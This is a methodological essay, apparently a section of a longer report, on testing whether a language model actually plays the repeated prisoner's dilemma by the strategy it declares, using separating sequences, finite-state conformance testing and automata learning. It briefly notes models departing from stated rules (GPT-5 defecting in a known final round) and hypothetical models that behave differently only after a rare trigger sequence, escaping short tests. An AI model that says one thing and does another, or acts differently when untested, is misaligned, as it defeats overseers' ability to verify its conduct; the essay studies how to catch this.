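In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) built an interface that let people without programming experience write complete strategies. A strategy consists of if-then instructions. The "if" part lists the outcomes of any number of the most recent rounds, and the "then" part is a move. If several instructions fit the history, the computer uses the longest. Everyone has to supply a first move and a default move for histories that no other instruction fits, and the interface rejects two instructions with the same "if" part but different moves, so a strategy always gives exactly one move.

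Tit-for-Two-Tats takes six instructions in this system. Two strikes in a row, which Romero and Rosokha call Lenient Grim 2, takes five:

1. Cooperate in the first round.
2. By default, defect.
3. After (C,C), cooperate.
4. After (C,D), cooperate.
5. After (C,D), (C,D), defect.

Once the player has defected, only the default applies, so the player defects for the rest of the game. The rule "two strikes in total" is harder to write because the two betrayals can be any number of rounds apart, and each possible gap needs its own instruction. That takes 22 instructions for a game of twenty rounds and infinitely many for a game with no fixed limit. A tester who uses this format for language models should therefore also let them use counters, such as "the number of times the partner has defected so far".

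Romero and Rosokha let their subjects write longer instructions. They analysed the 82 people who passed a quiz on the interface, and 65 of them used at least one instruction that looked back three rounds or more. A common type prescribed defection after several rounds of mutual cooperation. A one-round table could not have recorded it, because such a table has only one entry for (C,C).

People could override their instructions during ten practice games, and they did so in 4 per cent of rounds overall and 2 per cent in the last game. These low rates may overstate how closely people kept to their original instructions, because they could also edit the instructions during a game to produce the move they wanted. A test of a declaration has to rule out such edits.

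### Settling the reading before the test

The tester should write down the final machine before seeing any moves. Otherwise the tester could choose the reading afterwards, and a model could pass if its moves happened to fit any of the four.

Follow-up questions can settle most of the differences, but they shouldn't reveal the histories used in the test. If the tester asks what the model would do after betrayals in rounds 3 and 6 and then tests that history, the model may simply repeat its answer. Two general questions are enough to separate the four readings: "Do the two betrayals have to come in consecutive rounds?" and "Once you have started defecting, what would make you cooperate again?" The tester can also ask about features the test doesn't involve, so that the questions don't reveal what the test covers.

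General questions can still suggest answers. A model asked whether the betrayals have to be consecutive will probably say yes or no, even if its rule didn't cover the point. It is safer to ask the model first to restate its rule precisely enough that somebody else could play in its place, and then to ask narrower questions only about what remains unclear. Asking each narrower question in several new conversations, with the wording reversed in half of them, shows whether the model answers consistently or just agrees with whichever wording it is given.

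Sometimes the model's answers conflict. For example, it may say in one conversation that the betrayals must be consecutive and in another that any two will do. The tester should then keep a set of admissible rules, made up of every rule that fits the declaration and at least one of the clarifications. A move counts against the model only if every rule in the set prescribes the other move. If the set contains all four readings, the model breaks all of them if it defects after a single betrayal, or if the partner's first two defections come in consecutive rounds and the model cooperates immediately afterward.

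But checking moves one at a time is too lenient, because a model could follow a different reading in each game. Suppose the partner defects in rounds 3 and 6 of the first game, and the model defects in round 7 and cooperates in round 8. Only the fresh count fits those moves. In a second game, the partner defects in rounds 2 and 3, and the model defects in rounds 4 and 5. The fresh count requires cooperation in round 5, so no reading fits both games, even though at least one reading permits each move. The tester should cross off readings as the model breaks them and record a failure once none is left, with some allowance for slips.

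This procedure gives the model the benefit of the doubt, so a vague declaration, which admits many rules, is easy to satisfy. A model that promises only to "respond appropriately" can't fail. The tester should count such a result as untested, not as a pass, and report for how many of the test histories the admissible rules prescribe the same move. The tester should also report conflicting clarifications separately, because a model that explains its rule differently each time has not declared a single rule.

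### The last round, mistakes and random forgiveness

Even clear answers to both general questions may not cover the last round. "Cooperate unless betrayed twice" prescribes cooperation there if the partner has behaved well, but GPT-5 defected in the final round when Pal and colleagues told it the length of the game. The tester can ask whether the rule has an exception for a known last round, or can keep the length uncertain. If the model has been told the length and has not answered that question, either move is admissible in the last round.

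The model's own mistakes are harder to deal with because "betrayed" is ambiguous. If the model defects by accident and the partner defects once in return, some people would call that a betrayal and others a fair response. The three-state machines above count it as a strike, because their arrows depend only on the partner's moves. Under the five instructions for two strikes in a row, only the default applies after an accidental defection, so one mistake makes the player defect forever. Someone who says "two strikes in a row" has not clearly agreed to that. If the model gives no answer about its own mistakes, the tester should leave out histories in which the model has departed from its own rule, or allow both moves in them.

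A declared strategy that includes random forgiveness needs to give a probability. A model that says it will "usually" punish a second betrayal could make either move, so no single reply can contradict it. In their 2023 experiment, Romero and Rosokha let people set a probability of cooperating with a slider, and most of the strategies people built included some randomness. A language model can state a percentage or a range. The tester then has to repeat the same history many times and compare how often the model forgives with the rate it declared. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because a model that intends to forgive one time in ten may be unable to randomise at that rate, as in the rock, paper, scissors example.

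### Whether asking for a rule changes the play

All these questions might change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. In people the effect seems to be small. While one group in Romero and Rosokha's 2017 experiment was writing instructions and the other was still choosing every move by hand, the first cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds and the second in 66 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) compared the moves people chose in advance for each contingency with those they made when they reached the same histories in play, and found no significant difference (p = 0.24). Dal Bó and Fréchette also found small differences. However, these studies compared cooperation rates, which could stay the same even if replies to rare histories changed.

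People's plans can also go out of date. In Romero and Rosokha's first group, the subjects' instructions ran automatically for thirty games, and the cooperation rate over the last twenty was 56 per cent. It rose to 76 per cent when the subjects chose by hand again. Romero and Rosokha suggest that the subjects were still learning. Only 26 of the group's 44 subjects played the final games by hand, because one session ran out of time.

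Language models may be more sensitive. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play the prisoner's dilemma and three games with differently ranked payoffs, for ten rounds each. In half of the 19,200 games, both players sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before every move. Switching is the share of rounds after the first in which a player changed its move from the round before. Across all games, messages reduced switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. Switching fell significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and rose significantly in five, all with stories about friends or colleagues. The table gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma, in per cent.

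| Model | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages | Cooperation, no messages | Cooperation, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2 | 13.1 | 43.7 | 90.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2 | 23.6 | 48.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0 | 21.5 | 71.8 | 82.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3 | 35.5 | 70.5 | 79.8 |

Averaged over the four models, messages raised cooperation by about 23 percentage points, far more than elicitation did in any of the human experiments. But the prompt told the models not to disclose their choice of strategy, so the messages were not declarations, and each player also read a message from its partner. Qwen and Granite also behaved unusually without messages, changing their move at every opportunity in more than 80 per cent of their prisoner's dilemma records. Lorè and colleagues could not rule out that these models tended to avoid repeating their last answer. If so, the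 messages may have interrupted that habit rather than strengthened a strategy.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of a model's own words. The researchers replayed recorded games, changed only the text shown just before a move, and calculated how likely the model was to switch moves between adjacent rounds. Compared with no text, the model's own message reduced this probability by 4.7 percentage points in Qwen and 1.6 in Falcon, and had almost no effect in Gemma and Granite. Four irrelevant sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points in Qwen, 4.8 in Falcon and 2.4 in Granite. Some of a message's effect can therefore come from adding any text at all.

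These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may react differently. A tester can check whether asking for a declaration changes a model's play by giving the same histories to three groups of fresh conversations: one in which the model has declared a rule, one in which it has read an unrelated text of similar length, and one with neither. If the first group's replies differ from the second's, asking has changed the play, and the test results apply only to how the model plays after being asked for a rule.

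## Building partner moves that separate the declared rule from its rivals

After writing the declared rule as an exact machine, the tester looks for partner moves that a rival rule would answer differently. A list of partner moves is a separating sequence if two or more rules reply to it differently. A diagnostic round is one in which the declared rule and at least one rival prescribe different moves. Nice rules, which never defect first, all cooperate as long as the partner does, so the partner has to defect to separate them, and when it defects matters.

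The methods below are for deterministic rules that depend only on the partner's moves. Rules that also depend on the player's own recorded mistakes need a different kind of test (see "Putting the history in front of the model"). Random rules and slips need repeated trials (see "Scoring the moves").

### Choosing the rivals

The most obvious rivals are the other readings of the model's words. A model may settle on Tit-for-Two-Tats as the meaning of "cooperate unless betrayed twice" and still play by a reading it rejected. The tester can also look for readings that nobody raised during the clarification. For example, a player might treat a run of defections as a single betrayal and defect forever only when a second run begins.

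Another group of rivals consists of rules that people and models often follow. It includes the five standard rules, and a model may fall back on one of them whatever it has declared. Experiments suggest adding Forgiver, which matched Claude Sonnet 4's replies to Pal and colleagues' one-round questions, and rules that defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation, which many of Romero and Rosokha's subjects wrote.

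The tester can generate further rivals by making small changes to the declared rule, much as engineers do when they check whether a device follows its design. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, distinguish output faults, where the device gives a wrong output, from transfer faults, where it goes to a wrong next state. Tit-for-Two-Tats has three states and six arrows. Changing the move in one state gives three rivals, and redirecting one arrow to either of the other two states gives twelve more. Each of these 15 rivals plays differently from Tit-for-Two-Tats against at least one partner.

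A model could plausibly follow some of the 15. In one, for example, a further defection takes the player from "punishing" back to "clear", so the player punishes two consecutive betrayals for exactly one round, whatever the partner does in that round. A tester listing rivals by hand could easily overlook this rule.

### Finding the shortest separating sequence

To separate two rules, the tester runs their machines side by side on the same partner moves and looks for the first disagreement. A breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one length before any longer one, finds the shortest sequence that works:

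1. Put both machines in their starting states. If these prescribe different moves, the rules already differ in the first round.
2. From each pair of states found so far, work out the pair that follows if the partner cooperates and the pair that follows if it defects.
3. Ignore any pair that has come up before, because it can only lead to the same results again.
4. Stop when the two states in a pair prescribe different moves. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the new pairs.

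The table shows the search for "two strikes in total" and "two strikes in a row", with each state's move in brackets.

| Partner's moves so far | Two strikes in total | Two strikes in a row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | clear (C) | clear (C) | same move |
| C | clear (C) | clear (C) | pair already seen |
| D | warned (C) | warned (C) | same move |
| D C | warned (C) | clear (C) | same move |
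| D D | punishing (D) | punishing (D) | same move |
| D C C | warned (C) | clear (C) | pair already seen |
| D C D | punishing (D) | warned (C) | different moves |

The shortest sequence of partner moves that separates the two rules is D C D, after which they prescribe different moves in the fourth round. After D D, both rules prescribe defection forever, so no later move by the partner can separate them.

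The search always ends because two machines with three states each can form only nine pairs. If machines with m and n states ever reply differently to the same partner, some sequence of at most m + n − 2 partner moves separates them, so four moves are enough for two three-state machines. If the search runs out of new pairs without finding a disagreement, the rules give the same replies to every partner. This happens with the four tables that all amount to Always Cooperate.

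Separating Tit-for-Two-Tats from two strikes in a row requires a different sequence of partner moves, D D C. Under both rules, the player starts punishing after the second defection, but the partner's return to cooperation ends the punishment only under Tit-for-Two-Tats.

### One sequence for eight rules

The same search works for a larger set of rules. The tester tracks the current state of every machine and which rules have given identical replies so far, and stops when no two rules have identical replies. For a handful of rules, a computer can just as easily try every sequence of one to five moves, since there are only 62.

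For the four readings of "betrayed twice" and four standard rules, the shortest separating sequence of partner moves is D C D D C. The table shows the replies. Each reply depends on the partner's moves in earlier rounds, so five partner moves produce six replies, and the partner's sixth move doesn't matter.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
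| **Partner's move** | D | C | D | D | C | any |
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | D | C | D | D | C |
| Grim | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Tit-for-Two-Tats | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| Two strikes in total | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Two strikes in a row | C | C | C | C | D | D |
| Two strikes and a fresh count | C | C | C | D | C | C |

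No two rows are the same. Always Defect is missing because it differs from all eight in the first round.

The partner needs at least five moves to separate two pairs of rules. To separate two strikes in total from two strikes in a row, the partner must defect twice with a cooperative round in between before it ever defects twice in succession. Otherwise both rules already call for permanent punishment. To separate two strikes in a row from Tit-for-Two-Tats, the partner must defect twice in succession and cooperate at some later point. The shortest sequence that meets both conditions, and the only one of five moves, is D C D D C, where D is defect and C is cooperate. Its second defection is both the second of the separated defections and the first of the adjacent ones.

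All eight rules stay in their starting state while the partner cooperates, so the tester can put these five moves after any number of cooperative rounds without changing the expected replies. This is useful because a language model's response to a betrayal may depend on how much cooperation came before it, as Llama's did in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Starting the sequence in round 1 in some games and in round 11 in others would show whether ten rounds of cooperation change the model's replies.

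A tester who only wants to check a declaration may need fewer moves, because the moves have to separate the declared rule from its rivals but not the rivals from one another. If the model has declared Tit-for-Two-Tats, the four moves D D D C are enough, because Tit-for-Two-Tats gives the replies C C D D C and none of the other seven rules does. Two strikes in total and two strikes in a row both give C C D D D, but the tester doesn't have to tell them apart. If the model has declared two strikes in a row, the tester still needs all five moves.

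### Rivals that the sequence misses

The partner moves D C D D C separate only the rules the tester designed them to separate. They distinguish Tit-for-Two-Tats from ten of the 15 small variations on it, but not from the other five. For example, a player who punishes two consecutive defections for exactly one round replies C C C C D C, as Tit-for-Two-Tats prescribes, because the partner never defects during the punishment.

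Adding one more defection fixes this omission and several others. The sequence D C D D D C separates eleven rules, the original eight and three more versions of "betrayed twice". The table gives the seven versions' replies in rounds 1 to 7.

| Rule | Replies to D C D D D C |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-Two-Tats | C C C C D D C |
| Two strikes in total | C C C D D D D |
| Two strikes in a row | C C C C D D D |
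| Two strikes and a fresh count | C C C D C C C |
| Fresh count, but a defection during the punishment counts as the next first strike | C C C D C D C |
| Two in a row, then exactly one round of punishment | C C C C D C C |
| Two in total, then punishment until the partner cooperates | C C C D D D C |

Sometimes a single game can't separate the declared rule from all its rivals. Suppose the model declares two strikes in total, and the rivals are two strikes in a row and a rule that counts a run of defections as one betrayal. If the partner's first two defections are adjacent, the declared rule and two strikes in a row both prescribe defection from then on, so that game can't separate them. If a cooperative round comes between the first two defections, the declared rule and the run-counting rule both prescribe defection forever. The tester therefore has to play two fresh games, one where the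 partner plays D D and one where it plays D C D. Adapting the partner's moves to the model's replies wouldn't help, because all three rules prescribe cooperation until the tester has committed to one order or the other.

### Choosing moves during the game

In an adaptive test, the tester sees each reply before choosing the partner's next move. For the eight rules, this saves some moves because the tester can stop as soon as only one rule fits the replies.

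| If the model follows | Partner moves needed to identify it |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 2 |
| Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 3 |
| Always Cooperate, two strikes in total, two strikes and a fresh count | 4 |
| Tit-for-Two-Tats, two strikes in a row | 5 |

If the eight rules are equally likely, the adaptive test needs 3.75 partner moves on average, compared with five for the fixed test. The whole saving comes from stopping early, because the partner still plays D C D D C up to that point. No other choice of moves would identify all eight rules in a single game with a lower average. In the worst case, the adaptive test still takes five moves. Stopping early also means relying on a single reply, which may have been a slip.

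Adaptive tests have a greater advantage with larger machines. Lee and Yannakakis study how to work out which state a known machine started in, a problem that resembles working out which of several rules a player follows. For some machines, no fixed sequence of inputs reveals the starting state, and for others the shortest such sequence is exponentially long. An adaptive test doesn't always exist either, but when one does, its length grows at most with the square of the number of states, according to a talk by Yannakakis (2006).

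Results from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, suggest caution about letting another language model choose the partner's moves. The researchers gave 19 models 96 hidden systems to work out by trying inputs and seeing the outputs. In one of the six tasks, the hidden system was an opponent with a secret game strategy, and the model had to explore it and then score as highly as possible against it. Allowing more exploration brought negligible improvement on that task.

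Yin and colleagues also tested whether models used feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini had to infer the rules behind logic circuits and ciphers, either seeing each output immediately or seeing none until the last exploration turn. A good adaptive tester should have done better with immediate feedback, but all three models performed about equally in both versions. When o4-mini explored one circuit, it mostly switched on one input at a time, in order, whether or not it could see the results. Yin and colleagues didn't run this comparison on the game task. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may explore better. Either way, for rules with only a few states, a computer search is guaranteed to find the shortest separating sequence and takes almost no time.

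### From a list of rivals to a guarantee

The model may be following a rule that isn't on the list of rivals, however long the list is. Conformance testing, the branch of computer science that checks whether a black box behaves like a given machine, can rule out every other machine up to a certain size, whether or not it is on the list.

In their survey *Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines* (1996), Lee and Yannakakis trace the subject to a 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments" by Edward Moore, who posed the problem and asked for a better solution than his own. Hennie gave a partial answer in 1964, but in general his tests were exponentially long. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) presented a practical method for devices that a tester can reliably return to the start. Vasilevskii had independently reached similar results in the Soviet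 Union. By 1996, Lee and Yannakakis could cite 153 publications on the subject.

To test many of these rules, the tester must be able to restart the game. Under Grim, or either rule that punishes forever after two strikes, no partner move can restore cooperation once punishment begins, so the tester can trigger punishment only once per game. With a language model, the tester can start again by opening a new conversation, provided nothing carries over from earlier ones.

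Chow's method, known as the W-method, builds its games from two sets of partner moves. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the recipe:

- A state cover contains a sequence that leads to each state. For Tit-for-Two-Tats, no moves at all leave the player in clear, D leads to warned, and D D leads to punishing.
- A characterisation set contains sequences that tell the states apart. Here one extra D is enough. A player who is punishing defects already, and after one more D a warned player defects but a clear one cooperates.
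- The tester joins every sequence in the first set to every sequence in the second, with up to k + 1 arbitrary moves in between. The number k is how many more states the model's rule may have than the declared one.

With k = 0, the tester assumes that the model's rule has at most three states. After the tester drops sequences that are the start of a longer one, four games remain, with 13 partner moves in total. Each game determines where one arrow of the machine leads. The same partner moves reach the states in all four readings of "betrayed twice", so the same four games work for any of them, though the expected replies differ.

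| Partner's moves | Arrow it settles | Tit-for-Two-Tats | Two strikes in total | Two strikes in a row | Two strikes and a fresh count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C D | from clear, if the partner cooperates | C C C | C C C | C C C | C C C |
| D C D | from warned, if the partner cooperates | C C C C | C C C D | C C C C | C C C D |
| D D C D | from punishing, if the partner cooperates | C C D C C | C C D D D | C C D D D | C C D C C |
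| D D D D | from punishing, if the partner defects | C C D D D | C C D D D | C C D D D | C C D C C |

To prove this for Tit-for-Two-Tats, suppose the model's rule has at most three states and the model gives all the expected replies. It cooperates at the start, cooperates after D and defects after D D. The state after D D must differ from the other two because it prescribes a different move. The starting state must differ from the state after D because, if the partner defects next, the model then cooperates in the first case and defects in the second. The rule therefore has exactly these three states, and we only need to determine where the four remaining arrows lead.

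In the game C D, the model cooperates after each of the partner's two moves. If the partner's cooperation had led to warned, the following defection would have led to punishing and the model would have defected, so the cooperation must have led to clear. The games D C D and D D C D determine two more arrows in the same way. After D D D the model defects, and punishing is the only state in which it defects, so the last arrow must lead from punishing back to punishing, which makes the machine Tit-for-Two-Tats.

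The last move of D D D D is redundant for this rule, but for the fresh count it shows whether a defection during the punishment starts the new count.

The four games exclude all 1,053 other deterministic rules that have at most three states and react only to the partner's moves. These include Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat, Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and all 15 small changes to Tit-for-Two-Tats.

### Rules with more states

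The guarantee covers only rules with up to three states, and a plausible four-state rule can pass all four games. This rule defects after two consecutive defections if the partner has never cooperated, but once the partner has cooperated, it tolerates two and defects only after the third. In the four games, it plays exactly as Tit-for-Two-Tats does. The shortest sequence of partner moves that separates them is C D D, after which Tit-for-Two-Tats defects and the more tolerant rule cooperates. Llama's replies in Pal and colleagues' experiment showed a similar tolerance.

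To exclude all rules of up to four states, the tester sets k = 1. The recipe then gives eight games with 34 partner moves in total: C C D, C D D, D C C D, D C D D, D D C C D, D D C D D, D D D C D and D D D D D. In general, testing Tit-for-Two-Tats takes 2^(k+2) games and 2^k × (4k + 13) partner moves.

| States allowed | Games | Partner moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 34 |
| 5 | 16 | 84 |
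| 8 | 128 | 1,056 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 10,616,832 |

The amount of testing required roughly doubles with each extra state, because each state adds another arbitrary move, either C or D. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* calls the number of extra states a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box.

 

According to the same 2022 paper, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of states in the declared rule, but exponentially with the number of extra states.

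The games exclude more rivals than the table suggests. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, prove that the W-method also detects some much larger machines, depending on how far their extra states lie from the ones the tester has already reached. For Tit-for-Two-Tats, the eight games also exclude every rival of up to seven states in which each state is at most one partner move away from a state reached by no moves, D or D D. With k = 2, the same result covers rivals of up to 15 states that are at most two moves away. Such a test is therefore good at finding departures that appear soon after the first few betrayals, but poor at finding those that need a long history.

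### Why language models have no known bound

No finite set of games can exclude every other rule. As Vaandrager and Melse explain, if the longest test has N moves, a machine can follow the specification for N moves and then do something else. Testers therefore have to assume a limit on the machine's number of states. Even for ordinary software, they have little basis for choosing a small limit, because one more yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Peleska (2008) notes in a tutorial that hardware makes every real system finite, but that this limit is far too large to be useful in practice.

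The difficulty is greater for a language model because it reads the whole history before each move and could react to the round number, the total number of defections or any other feature of the record. A model that follows Tit-for-Two-Tats for 19 rounds and then defects in round 20 against a partner who has always cooperated would pass every test shorter than 20 rounds. A machine for this rule needs at least 20 states because it has to count the rounds, so a tester would need more than half a million games to guarantee detection with the W-method.

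GPT-5's defection in the tenth and last round of Pal and colleagues' games was a change of this kind, and no shorter test would have revealed it. A tester who suspects a particular late change can look for it with one long game, which takes far less testing than allowing for 20 states. For example, a 20-round game with a cooperative partner would reveal a defection in round 20. But this works only for changes the tester thinks of. Moore's early examples included "combination lock" machines, which behave unusually only after one particular sequence of inputs. If a model changed its play only after one particular sequence of ten partner moves, the tester would have to find that sequence among 1,024.

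Limiting the length of the game instead of the number of states gives a different guarantee. In a six-round game, there are 32 sequences of five partner moves. If the tester plays all 32 and the model always replies as declared, then the model follows its declaration against every partner in games of that length, however many states its rule has. This still assumes that the model is deterministic and reacts only to the partner's moves. The guarantee doesn't extend to round 7, and a 20-round game again has 524,288 sequences.

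The tester should state the chosen limit in the result. A model that passes the four games follows either Tit-for-Two-Tats or a rule that needs more than three states. A model that passes all 32 six-round games follows its declared rule for six rounds.

### Learning the rule instead of checking it

A tester could also ignore the declaration and try to infer the model's rule from its replies. Computer scientists call this automata learning. In the active version, a learning program chooses inputs, observes the outputs and builds a machine that reproduces them. It then looks for an input sequence on which the machine's outputs differ from those of the system being tested, and revises the machine if it finds one.

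Suppose the model follows Tit-for-Two-Tats. A learner might first observe that the model cooperates at the start, after C and after D. The simplest machine that fits is Always Cooperate, which has one state. A learner that assumes the model's rule has at most one state stops there, with the wrong answer. If it allows for a second state, it must also try every sequence of two moves, and it finds that the model defects after D D. It now needs three states to explain the replies, and to work out their transitions it plays the same four games as a tester who knew the rule from the beginning.

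The learner still has to check its final machine. Kocsis and colleagues note that a common method is conformance testing, with the learned machine used as the specification. Learning therefore still requires an upper limit on the number of states. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) makes the same point and notes that, in practice, this limit is hard to estimate and the tests take a lot of resources. With a declaration, the tester doesn't have to find the first machine, or build and test any wrong ones along the way.

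Passive learning builds a machine from existing records, so it needs no new games, but it has the same weakness as ordinary play. If both players always cooperated in the recorded games, it would produce a machine with one state, Always Cooperate, whatever rule the model had declared. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) used passive learning to build probabilistic machines from logs of a language-model agent that tried to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each. In one scenario, after discovering that it could run any command as administrator, the agent took over the computer at once in 30 per cent of cases and explored further in the rest.

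Active learning is most useful when a model declares no rule or fails the test of the one it declared. After a failed test, the tester can compare the learned machine with the declared one to find the shortest sequence of partner moves on which they differ. If the model declared Tit-for-Two-Tats and the learned machine is two strikes in a row, that sequence is D D C, which shows that the two differ in how the punishment ends.

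## Putting the history in front of the model

A tester who has chosen the partner's moves still has to show them to the model. One way is to have the model play a live game against a scripted partner, whose moves follow a fixed list. Another is to write out the record of an invented game and ask the model for the next move. The tester can also copy a real game at some round and continue the copies with different partner moves. The choice matters because the model made its own earlier moves in a live or copied game, whereas the tester made them up in a written record.

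### Live, written and branched games

In a live game, the tester controls only the partner's moves. A model that follows its own rule will therefore never reach most histories, and a slip by the model can spoil the history the tester wanted. An advantage of live games is that every model faces the same partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives this as a reason for using fixed partners, since differences between models then can't come from partners adapting to them.

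The tester can write a record of both players' moves, as Pal and colleagues did in their one-round and two-round prompts. This lets the tester present any history and get the model's reply to it with a single request. The drawback is that the model never made the moves the record attributes to it.

In a branched game, the model plays for real up to some round, and the tester then continues several copies in different ways. Because both players move at the same time, the tester can change the partner's move in the last copied round without changing the model's. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses this method in a game where language-model agents talk, vote and try to work out each other's hidden roles. The researchers ran thirty games, saved each one at the start of every day, and replayed the saved days with one player's speech rewritten. Their model could answer the same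 prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, so they also replayed each day with nothing rewritten to measure how much the outcome varied anyway. Tests of declared strategies need the same control, in which some copies continue with the partner's original moves.

The copy has to include everything the model saw. In the experiments by Lorè and colleagues, for example, the program sent each model the rules before round 1, and the model's acknowledgement stayed in its conversation. The replay program had to restore that acknowledgement even though nobody scored it.

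The table compares the three methods for 50 trials. In each trial, the partner plays D C D D C after ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Each trial requires the model's replies in rounds 11 to 16.

| Method | What the tester controls | Requests to the model | Histories within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live game | the partner's moves | 800 | those that the model's own moves lead to |
| Written record | both players' moves | 300 | all |
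| Branched game | the partner's moves and the choice of a real opening | 310 | those that the model's own moves lead to from that opening |

If the tester needs only the reply in round 16, the written record takes 50 requests. The branched figure is for a single opening shared by all 50 copies, so anything unusual the model wrote in those ten rounds would affect every trial. Using five openings with ten copies each would reduce this risk and take 350 requests.

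Many experiments restate the whole history as text before each move of a live game. A written record of the same history in the same format gives the model an identical prompt. If the provider keeps nothing between requests, the model's responses to the two can differ only by chance.

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) distinguishes "full-chat" prompts, which contain the model's previous responses, from summaries, which usually put past rounds in a table. Singh and colleagues supplied earlier rounds as chat messages. Writing a record in that format takes much more invention than listing the moves, because the tester has to make up the model's replies, including any reasons it would have given.

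### Recomputing what each rule prescribes

Suppose the partner plays D C D. In a live game, a player following Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2, because the two moves in round 1 differed. The moves in round 2 also differ, so it defects again in round 3. Both players defect in round 3, so their moves match and the player cooperates in round 4.

Now suppose the tester writes a record with the same partner moves, but in which the model cooperated all three times: (C,D), (C,C), (C,D). The moves in the last round differ, so Win-Stay Lose-Shift prescribes defection. A tester who scored the model's reply against the live prediction would fail a model that followed the rule and pass one that always cooperates.

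The tester must therefore run every rule on the record the model sees. Of the eight rules that the sequence D C D D C separates, only Win-Stay Lose-Shift prescribes a different move here, because the other seven depend only on the partner's moves. Outside those eight, Forgiver and other rules that depend on the player's own moves can also change.

A tester would naturally write a record in which the model makes the moves its declared rule prescribes. If a rival rule would have prescribed different moves, the record is an own-departure history for that rival. For example, if the model declared Tit-for-Two-Tats and the partner plays D C D D C, the record shows the model playing C C C C D. Before each round from round 2 on, the tester shows the model the record of the earlier rounds. The table shows what two rivals prescribe at each point.

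| Rival | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat, live or on the record | C | D | C | D | D | C |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift, live | C | D | D | C | D | D |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift, on the record | C | D | C | D | D | D |

These two rules differ in three rounds of a live game but only in round 6 of the record, so a single wrong reply there could lead the tester to confuse them. All eight rules still give different sets of replies on this record, but the tester has to check this again for each new one.

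### Histories in which the model has broken its rule

Only with a written record can the tester choose to present a history in which the model has already departed from its declared rule. In a live or branched game, such histories occur only when the model slips or was never following the rule. If the tester edits one of the model's moves in a copied game, the copy becomes a written record.

These histories can tell apart rules that no partner could tell apart in live play. Three of the rules discussed earlier have versions that prescribe the same moves as long as the player makes no mistakes. The versions prescribe different moves after (C,C), (D,C), where the player has defected once without provocation.

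| Rule | Version that prescribes cooperation | Version that prescribes defection |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | "cooperate until the partner defects" | the table of replies to the last round |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | the two-state machine | the definition that compares both players' moves |
| Two strikes in a row | the three-state machine | Romero and Rosokha's five instructions |

Unless the declaration covers the model's own mistakes, the reply shows only how the model fills a gap in its rule.

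Own-departure histories can also show whether the model's own past moves affect its next one. If the partner played D C D, there are eight possible histories, because the model may have cooperated or defected in each of the three rounds. Tit-for-Tat prescribes defection after all eight. Win-Stay Lose-Shift prescribes defection after the four in which the model cooperated in the last round, and cooperation after the other four.

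A model may react to its own recorded moves even when its rule does not depend on them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models made ten choices in a row between two actions, with instructions to choose each action with a given probability. When the prompt asked for equal probabilities and hid the earlier choices, Gemma 4 chose one of the actions 74 per cent of the time. When the prompt showed the earlier choices, the figure fell to exactly 50 per cent because the model alternated between the two actions. All 48 of its sequences contained five of each action, which real coin flips would almost never produce.

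This matters most for declarations that include random forgiveness. A model that declares it will forgive one defection in ten may treat nine recorded punishments as a sign that forgiveness is due. The tester can vary the model's recorded moves while keeping the partner's moves the same, and see whether the rate of forgiveness changes.

If a model has declared Tit-for-Tat and the record shows it cooperating after each of two defections, the model might also infer that it has changed strategy. The tester could add that these moves were entered by mistake, but this might also change how the model treats the partner's defections. Telling the model that it is taking over from another player avoids a false statement about who made the moves, but the model may then start afresh. The tester should therefore first ask the model whether its declared rule counts a predecessor's moves as the player's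 own.

### Leaving the declaration in view

The tester also has to decide whether the model can see its declaration while it plays. If it can, the test measures whether the model keeps to a stated plan. If the moves come from a fresh conversation without the declaration, the test measures whether the model can correctly describe how it plays when it has not announced a rule. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

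For the first test, the tester should leave the declaration in the conversation without adding an instruction to follow it. An added instruction would make the test measure whether the model obeys a rule in its prompt, almost regardless of who wrote the rule. The tester should also keep the declaration in the model's own words, followed by any clarifications the model gave.

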